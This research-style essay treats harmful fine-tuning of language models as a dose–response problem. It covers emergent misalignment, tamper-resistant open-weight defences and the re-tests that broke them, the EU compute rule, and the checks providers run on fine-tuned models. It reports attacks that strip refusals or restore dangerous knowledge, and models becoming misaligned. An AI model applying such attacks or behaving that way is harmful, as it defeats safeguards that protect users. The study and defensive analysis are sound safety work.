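An OpenAI experiment comes close to testing this. Wang and colleagues started with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at programming tests, as much as tripled that rate. The increase appeared only in kinds of misalignment the model already showed, such as suggesting suicide to people with ordinary problems. When the researchers fine-tuned the normal, safety-trained GPT-4o on human-written data, misalignment stayed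 below 1% unless the model also became incoherent. Crump and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, though the OpenAI team does not know whether it is common to other slightly misaligned models.

The argument is weaker when a model has no detectable background rate of unsafe behaviour. In the 2023 series that varied the number of epochs, GPT-3.5 answered none of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, yet the resulting curve was one of the steepest in the literature.

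### A different threshold for every prompt

People also differ in how much of a poison they can tolerate. Even if each person has a strict threshold, the share of the population affected at a given dose is the share whose threshold is at or below that dose, and this can rise smoothly from almost nothing as the dose increases. A study of a whole population may therefore find no threshold even when every member has one.

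A dose–response model can treat test prompts as individuals, each with its own threshold. Suppose a language model refuses each harmful prompt up to a certain number of training examples and gives a harmful answer after that. If these thresholds follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 100 examples and a standard deviation of 0.75 in natural logarithms, ten examples change the response to 0.1% of prompts. A test with 300 prompts would usually miss this, but a service that receives a million such prompts would answer about a thousand of them.

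Dubiński and colleagues found similar variation across individual questions. As the share of insecure code rose, misalignment increased steadily on some questions and appeared abruptly beyond a certain share on others. The average over all questions rose smoothly.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data can estimate these differences. Two files with 10% wrong answers can therefore have quite different effective doses, which would blur any threshold in data from many customers.

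A strict threshold for a single prompt may be a product of the test. Like Qi and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues had the model always pick the most likely next word (a temperature of zero), which can hide gradual change. For example, a prompt might have only two possible openings, a refusal and a harmful answer, with the log-odds of the harmful one starting at −6 and rising by 1 with every 100 training examples.

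| Examples | Probability of harmful answer | Answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | Refusal |
| 200 | 1.8% | Refusal |
| 400 | 12% | Refusal |
| 500 | 27% | Refusal |
| 700 | 73% | Harmful |

A tester working at temperature zero would report a threshold between 500 and 700 examples. But at 400 examples, users sampling at a temperature of 1 would already get a harmful reply about one time in eight. Experiments show signs of this. The Canadian researchers found their fine-tuned Llama models more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, and Nadaf measured a shift in the probabilities after a single training step.

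Testing at temperature zero probably doesn't explain all the zeros for code in Ouyang and colleagues' table, since Dubiński and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and still found very little misalignment on the standard questions. For finance and law, sampling 100 answers to each question from the existing models could show whether temperature explains the results, and would take little compute.

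### Radiation and the linear model

Radiation regulators have argued over the same question for decades. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose down to zero. This is hard to check because below a few hundred millirem it becomes much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

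The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1991 radiation standards on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The standards set maximum doses and also require operators to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), because under LNT every reduction prevents some cancers. In 2021 the commission rejected three petitions against the model. The petitioners had argued that low doses are harmless or even beneficial. *Denial of Petitions for Rulemaking Regarding Linear No-Threshold Model* (2021) records the commission's votes.

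On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order said the existing model lacked a "sound scientific basis". The commission published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as potentially the most significant revision since 1991. The proposal keeps the dose limits. It also keeps LNT but applies it more narrowly, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

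The NRC's proposal would eliminate ALARA, replacing the general duty to reduce exposure with specific measures that become stricter as doses approach the limit. The NRC argues that LNT may lead to overly cautious protection at low doses, and it expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA by July, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. At that time, the NRC expected to finish its rule within months. The rule was still a proposal on 27 August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

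So far, the dispute has not changed the maximum doses, only what operators must do below them. A fine-tuning provider faces a similar choice. If it believes there is a threshold, it can set a cap and let customers train however they like below it. If it doesn't, it has a reason to ask every customer to use the lowest learning rate and the fewest steps that still teach the task. Customers may lose little performance this way, since GPT-4o did almost as well on the insecure-code task at 3% of the default learning rate as at the full rate.

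### The margin of 10,000

For substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, European food regulators generally assume that no dose is completely safe, but they don't calculate the risk at low doses. Instead they report the margin of exposure, calculated from the lower bound on the BMD10 (the BMDL10).

In 2005, the scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) proposed treating a margin of 10,000 or more as a low concern for public health. The committee multiplied the usual factor of 100, which covers differences between species and between people, by two more factors of ten. It added the first because people also differ in how well their cells repair DNA and control cell division. It added the second because the BMDL10 is a dose with a measurable effect and nobody knows the shape of the curve below it.

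The margin helps regulators decide which contaminants need attention first, but EFSA does not use it to approve deliberately adding such substances to food. If the curve were a straight line from zero to the BMDL10, an animal exposed to one ten-thousandth of that dose would have an extra risk of at most one in 100,000.

Fine-tuning resembles exposure to these substances in that changes to the weights build up, much as mutations do when cells divide, and repair appears to be incomplete. But a margin of 10,000 would be unworkable. The BMD10 for obvious finance errors was about 76% wrong answers, or some 4,500 examples in a file of 6,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives less than half an example, so a single mistake in a customer's file would exceed the limit.

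Dividing by 100 instead would allow 45 wrong answers, and the extra risk would be 0.1% if risk rises in a straight line. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the customer uses the model. A chatbot that answers a million comparable questions would give about a thousand additional evil answers at that rate. These figures use the estimate rather than its lower bound, and they assume questions that don't resemble the training data.

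### More explicit harm, less misalignment

Threshold and linear models differ at low doses, but both assume that harm never falls as the dose rises. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* tested a version of this assumption in July 2026. The researchers had a judge rate how explicitly harmful four training sets were, then ran full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on each set. The misalignment rates are averages of a base model and a chat model, each trained with one seed. The last column gives the least-squares best fit among curves that never fall.

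| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers | Best never-falling fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 14.0% |

The never-falling curve flattens the peak at medical advice into a plateau. It understates the effect of the medical advice by about a third and overstates that of the sports advice by more than a factor of two. A provider that used the curve to screen files would also check less explicit files less strictly, and so might miss the medical advice, the most damaging of the four sets.

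However, explicitness is not really a dose, because it ranks four different training sets by one property, and the sets differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts in several training sets without changing the content and found that format alone can strongly affect how much misalignment a set causes. The researchers who rated the four sets suggest that the effect depends on how close the training task lies to broad misalignment in the model's internal representation and on how freely the training method can change the weights. They describe their direct measure of that distance as only weakly informative.

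Other results also suggest that the obviousness of errors is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, partly because the obvious errors led to more absurd answers, which they did not count. In Ouyang and colleagues' table, subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones when 90% of the training answers were wrong, but less when 75% were.

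Misalignment sometimes also falls as a quantity that does behave like a dose increases. In the study that produced the explicitness ratings, Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code with LoRA, and its misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, although the higher rank fitted the training data better. That result came from a single seed. Dubiński and colleagues have stronger evidence. When they asked GPT-4o what it would want if it could have one wish, using the prompt that resembled code, misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. With six seeds at each of the main shares, the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

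If the curve rises and then falls, a benchmark response of 10% can correspond to two doses. An analyst who tested only high doses might find the higher one and set the limit far too high. The case for testing only the longest run or the largest share that a service permits is also weaker, because a clean result at the maximum covers lower doses only if the curve never falls. A provider would also have to test several doses below the maximum and look at the results for individual questions as well as the average.

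## Open-weight models built to resist further training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can restrict how other people train it. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that keep their safeguards even after a large amount of harmful training. Such a model's resistance is the dose of harmful training it withstands before the safeguards fail.

### What immunisation requires

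Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a resistant model has to achieve. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and the highest acceptable level, φ. If harm(t) is the level after t steps of harmful training, the main condition comes in two versions:

strong resistance: harm(t) ≤ φ for every t

weak resistance: harm(t) ≤ φ for every t up to a stated budget

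A strongly resistant model would stay safe however much an attacker trained it. Weak resistance only increases the training needed to make the model harmful, in the hope that the attacker can't afford it. Rosati and colleagues prefer to set the harmfulness threshold, φ, at the model's level before the attack, which is stricter than allowing 10% extra risk. They assume that the attacker can't afford to train a new model from scratch, since no safeguard in the released weights could prevent that.

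Replacing a model's weights with random numbers would make it strongly resistant but useless, so a defence must meet other conditions as well. The model must stay about as capable as before, and the defence must hold against harmful data that the defender has not seen. Ideally, harmless fine-tuning should still work, because otherwise ordinary users would have a reason to remove the defence.

The budget in weak resistance resembles a benchmark dose, with φ as the benchmark response. But an attacker can choose the most damaging form of the dose. If T(a) is the number of steps that attack a needs to push harm above φ, then:

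resistance = the smallest T(a) over all possible attacks

A tester can try only some of the possible fine-tuning attacks. If 20 attacks of 1,000 steps each all fail, then 1,000 steps is a lower bound on the model's resistance to those 20, but another attack might succeed in 50 steps. Testing more attacks can only lower the estimate of the model's overall resistance or leave it unchanged.

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical way to slow every attack. One approach shapes the loss used in harmful training so that it curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The sharp curvature forces the attacker to use a low learning rate, which slows progress in the flatter directions. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because the loss can still fall quickly if it is steep near the released weights. The paper proposes also placing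 those weights on a plateau, where the gradient is small.

### TAR and its re-tests

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early defence, TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR repeatedly simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks on a model and adjusts its weights so that the safeguard survives them.

In their main experiments, the researchers suppressed weapons-related knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tried to restore it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, using 500 steps by default. They tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, on which random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the biosecurity scores.

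| Defence | Before the attacks | After the attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Four other methods | 30% to 50% | 61% to 66% |

By a new calculation, the attacks regained on average 17% of the score that TAR had removed, compared with 77% to 87% for the other methods. An average is a poor summary when an attacker can choose the most effective attack. Four of the 26 attacks could have restored the knowledge completely without pushing the average score above 35.2%, if most of the others achieved nothing. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied under LoRA-style training and under some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

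TAR also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions outside biology from 67% to 55%. It did little to preserve refusals. After five kinds of attack, the protected model's average harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) independently re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code never shuffled the training data, so every run gave the same result. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and kept the other settings, trying different random seeds was enough to make the defence fail.

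Changing the random seed could also defeat TAR. For both defences, small changes to the training settings, or even running the same attack with different software, could greatly change the results. Qi, Wei and colleagues describe TAR's original claim as resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version of the TAR paper, which cites the re-test, claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

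They suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers, as testers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured the protected models throughout the attack as well as at the end. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested each every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied a safety score (the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions) by an ability score, and they ranked the models by the total over the run. TAR came last, at 0.145, while the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316.

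TAR had a high safety score of 0.917 but an ability score of only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of about 0.75, so the TAR model got fewer answers right than it would have by guessing. It probably often failed to give a valid answer.

Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recovered for a while during an attack instead of declining steadily. An attacker can save checkpoints and keep the most harmful one, so a tester should use the highest level of harm measured at any point in the run.

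### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

They then fine-tuned the finished models on the kind of scientific text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier defences within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly defeated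 circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text.

This result concerns knowledge and may not extend to refusals. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another project, whose developers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from the training data. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. A model trained on filtered data might therefore stop refusing after fine-tuning on ten examples, as Llama 2 largely did, and still be unable to give a useful answer about biological weapons.

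The four harmful fine-tuning runs, two with LoRA and two without, all used the same learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues say that such tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. In their experiments, the filtered models could use dangerous information when a document in the prompt supplied it. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

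### Simulating longer attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) returns to TAR's idea of simulating attacks, but makes them longer. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original to give safe answers both with and without that change:

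loss = ½ × (loss on safe answers at weights + δ) + ½ × (loss on safe answers at weights)

PATCHER uses the same δ for 1,000 training steps before simulating a new attack, and goes through this cycle 15 times. Reusing δ keeps the training time to a little over twice that of ordinary safety training. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave weak protection. Protection improved quickly as the attacks grew to 300 steps, then levelled off.

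The researchers tested PATCHER on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Depending on the test set, 18% to 27% of replies were harmful, compared with 39% to 59% for the same model with ordinary safety training. On the larger Llama-3-8B, the ranges were 26% to 56% with PATCHER and 48% to 91% with ordinary safety training. If the PATCHER models gave almost no harmful replies before the attack, their BMD10 was below 2,000 steps, because all their rates after it were above 10%.

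The developers also varied the attack. With PATCHER, doubling the learning rate raised the Qwen model's average harmful-response rate from 21% to 45%, and a fivefold increase raised it to 64%. With ordinary safety training, the rates at those two settings were higher, at 57% and 80%. PATCHER showed no clear advantage when the attack used a different training objective.

A badly chosen test can make a vulnerable model look resistant. In one LoRA attack at the original learning rate, the harmful-response rate averaged about 1% for both PATCHER and ordinary safety training. A tester who tried only that attack would have judged both highly resistant.

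The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. With the main judge, Qwen3-Max, PATCHER reduced the average harmful-response rate by 59% compared with ordinary safety training. With four other judges, the reduction was only 22% to 27%, calculated here from the published rates. PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training with every judge, but the headline results probably overstate its advantage.

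### Ten times the steps for another $90

A defence that forces an attacker to take ten times as many steps may add very little to the attacker's costs. The attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, 10,000 steps would cost about $100 and 1,000 steps about $10. The attacks also used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so much larger attacks remain untested.

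O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more. They think data may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to obtain. They also say nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to the damage it does.

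Resistance to further training works better for keeping harmful knowledge out of a model than for preserving refusals, which a few harmful examples can remove. It may also stop being useful after one attacker succeeds, because if they publish the dataset or the altered model, everyone else can use it with little effort.

Some attackers may not need to train the model, and resistance measured in training steps does not cover such attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised harmful-response rates in protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning.

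### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, rather than looking for the smallest dose that removes refusals. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The model could browse the web for biology, and it practised on hacking puzzles for cybersecurity.

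The resulting models were less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

In toxicological terms, the researchers measured the response to a very high dose and did not estimate a benchmark dose. This suits open-weight models, because a developer can safely assume that someone will remove the refusals and needs to know how much harm the model can do without them. But the estimate is limited by the training methods and data that OpenAI tried in 2025, and attackers can keep applying newer ones to the same weights.

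Such tests seem to have been uncommon. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before OpenAI's study, found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models thoroughly tested what their models could do after the safeguards were removed.

A developer can use a resistance figure to compare versions of a model, or to decide whether to publish the weights or keep the model on its own computers. The developer can also recommend gentle fine-tuning settings to users who want to keep the safeguards. It can't use the figure to set a limit on fine-tuning, because nobody can enforce one after release. A margin of exposure would not help, because the attacker decides the dose. If someone finds an attack that needs much less training after the model is released, the developer can strengthen the next model but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

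## The European Union's one-third compute rule for modified models

A law can place duties on whoever trains a published model, even though the model's developer cannot control how people train it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a broad category that includes the models behind chatbots. The provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not say how much someone must change an existing model to become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold based on the amount of training.

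### When a modifier becomes a provider

The guidelines define training compute as the total number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, used in training. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

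Many developers don't publish their models' training compute. If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's figure, the Commission sets the cut-off at a third of the compute threshold for that model's legal category. The threshold is normally 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models, so the substitute cut-offs are about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²². The true cut-off is usually at least this high. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a modifier who doesn't know the figure faces a cut-off ten times lower than one who does.

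The rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider trains it further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, no matter how much training is done. Fine-tuning through a commercial service could count as modification by either the provider or the customer. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may matter. Since services usually keep the weights, a service's duties for its original model might extend to the versions its customers train.

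A modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes and the new training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

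The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In its report on a draft of the guidelines, the law firm Pinsent Masons said the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, have them recalled and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European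 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The one-third figure is in the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. The FAQ still gave that figure in April 2026.

### California's fixed figure

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a similar provision, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million, as Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 would impose new safety requirements for developers* (2024) explains. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* classed a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations as a derivative of the original model.

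An earlier version of California's SB 1047 was closer to the European rule. It set the threshold at 25% of the original model's training compute, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the amendment in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The later version used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of the 10²⁶ at which the bill began to cover a model. For an original model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the European threshold would be about 11 times California's.

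### Ten examples and a third of the original training

For an ordinary language model, the guidelines approximate training compute as:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 counts roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate the gradient. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, and someone fine-tunes it for five epochs on ten harmful examples of 200 tokens each. The calculations below are new.

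fine-tuning: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations

original training: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² operations

one third of the original: 2.8 × 10²² operations

The cut-off is about 67 million times the compute of a job like the one that made Llama 2 answer half of the harmful prompts in 2023. At the speed the guidelines assume for an H100, a common AI processor, the ten examples take less than a second of computing. A third of the original training would keep the same processor busy for 1.8 years. (This model would normally escape the rule anyway, because its original training falls just short of 10²³ operations.)

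The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so for full fine-tuning the rule amounts to a limit on tokens. A modifier could train this model on 667 billion tokens, or 667 million of these examples for five epochs, before reaching the cut-off. LoRA needs about two-thirds as much compute per token because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. A LoRA user could therefore process about a trillion tokens.

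Earlier estimates of Llama 2's benchmark dose, the dose that causes a 10% extra risk, ranged from 0.35 to 5.4 harmful examples. In compute, the European cut-off is between 120 million and 2 billion times that dose.

A much lower cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, because compute is a poor measure of the dose that causes safety loss. The next table applies the same formula to the experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, assuming 200 tokens per example.

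| Training | Operations | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch, eight combinations of settings | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 15.8% to 46.4% |

The Alpaca runs used a thousand times as much compute as fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples and did less damage. They also all used the same amount of compute, yet the highest harmful-response rate among them was nearly three times the lowest. The compute formula includes neither the learning rate nor the batch size. A compute cap low enough to block fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples would also block almost every legitimate customer.

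### What the rule is for

The Commission designed the rule to decide who must write the documentation for a heavily modified model, not to prevent safety loss. Compute suits the rule's purpose fairly well. A modifier can calculate it before training starts, either from the formula or from the number of processors, their speed and the hours they run. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% in the estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that outsiders can verify the figure, but it does not propose compute as a way to catch every harm that follows from a model's use.

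The rule also spares small firms. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, a third of 10²³ operations would cost about $56,000, and a third of 10²⁵ about $5.6 million. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand customer-service conversations takes too little compute for the rule to apply.

Compute may be harder to verify in practice than in principle. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their compute. But a 30% error could matter only to a modifier close to the cut-off.

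Even as a measure of how much a model has changed, compute has weaknesses. The Commission justifies a relative cut-off on the grounds that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This justifies adjusting for the number of parameters, but not for the amount of original training data, which the rule also does. In two of the guidelines' own examples, a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens could be trained on 4 trillion more before reaching the cut-off, while a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens could be trained on 12 trillion more.

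The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning and other techniques advance. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says its approach may change.

The rule's reasoning also affects who is responsible for small modifications. The Commission says the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the cut-off will change that risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the loss of refusals after brief fine-tuning, which has been publicly known since 2023. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the original provider has no comparable duty to assess risks. If someone removes such a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, this part of the Act requires neither that person nor the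 original provider to test the result.

The Commission could perhaps still call a small modification significant, since compute is only an indicative criterion. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed a third of the original compute, so modifiers below that threshold have little reason to expect the Commission to do this.

### Measuring behaviour instead

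A different kind of rule would compare the model's behaviour before and after modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, set out how this might work in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their preferred measure gives each model a score for several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

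distance = sum over all capabilities of |original score − modified score|

This would miss most safety loss. A model that keeps all its abilities but stops refusing has a distance of zero. One of the Llama models that Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA came close, losing many of its refusals but little of its general knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

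They also describe CAPA, an extension of Cohen's kappa that compares two models' answers question by question. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. CAPA works badly for refusals because a well-trained model gives nearly the same response to every harmful prompt. Suppose the original model answers one of 330 prompts harmfully, and a modified version answers that prompt and nine others harmfully. CAPA falls to 0.18, by a new calculation that treats each prompt as a two-choice question with refusal as the correct answer. If the modified version instead answers 165 prompts harmfully, the score is 0.01. Most of the drop therefore occurs before the harmful-response rate reaches 3%.

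Extra risk would be a better measure. The rule would have to specify the prompts, scoring method, test settings and highest acceptable extra risk. It should also require the modifier to show that the risk is below the limit, because requiring proof that the risk is above it would reward small tests, as the NOAEL does. With a limit of 10%, a background risk of zero and 95% confidence, a modifier who tests 330 randomly chosen prompts could pass with up to 23 harmful answers, while one who tests only 50 could pass with at most one.

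Such a rule would affect many more people than the compute rule. All eight Alpaca runs had an extra risk above 10%, so a small firm that trained on a public set of harmless instructions would fail. Making that firm a provider would require it to write a copyright policy but would do nothing for safety. Requiring repair and a second test would make more sense, especially since Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 to 50 safety examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) mentions another option, which is to require the original developer to prevent fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards. That could work for a hosted service but not for open weights.

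Someone would also have to run or check the tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff days before enforcement began. The guidelines acknowledge that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The computing may take little time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of training recipes like its own takes minutes to hours, and that access to the models is the greater obstacle.

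That paper also describes a legal precedent. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer may then retrain the device's software without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the new version meets acceptance criteria set in advance. A fine-tuning rule could work similarly, but one version's test result doesn't apply to the next, so every retrained version would need its own test.

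Regulators might avoid testing every model if they could predict the change in behaviour from the training. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing this for one method at a time, such as LoRA, by varying the compute, the data and other measures of the modification across several models and recording how much behaviour changes. If some combination of these measures predicted the change well enough, the regulator could turn a limit on behaviour into a limit on training. The experiments would be a dose–response study of safety loss if they measured harmful-response rates instead of capability scores. But a limit announced in advance would need a reliable bound on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides one, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

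## The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft run, and the limits a service could set

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service holds the finished model and can test it before the customer uses it, so the company doesn't have to predict how training will change the model. OpenAI and Microsoft both run such tests and also screen the training data.

### What the companies check

Microsoft screens each uploaded file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If any of these exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and checks its replies for the same kinds of harm. If the harmful replies exceed an "acceptable rate", the customer can't use the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for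 jobs that fail either check.

Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, and the document doesn't state the severity level or the acceptable rate. It covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the checks on newer models may differ.

OpenAI also rejects some files before training. One customer quoted the rejection message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum. According to the message, the file either contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or was an attempt to produce outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies a limit on the number or share of bad examples, but the message doesn't include the limit.

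OpenAI tests all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. Its guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes how OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, threats, violence, self-harm, propaganda, illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many replies in any one category fail. Developers can see which categories their model failed. The guide gives neither the pass marks nor the number of test prompts.

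The companies limit the dose by screening training data and the response by testing the fine-tuned model. The test's pass mark serves as the benchmark response, so outsiders who don't know it can't tell how much loss of safety the companies accept. Neither company lists deception or power seeking among the categories it checks, so a model with emergent misalignment might pass. GPT-4o became misaligned in this way after training on insecure code, but it still refused almost all harmful requests.

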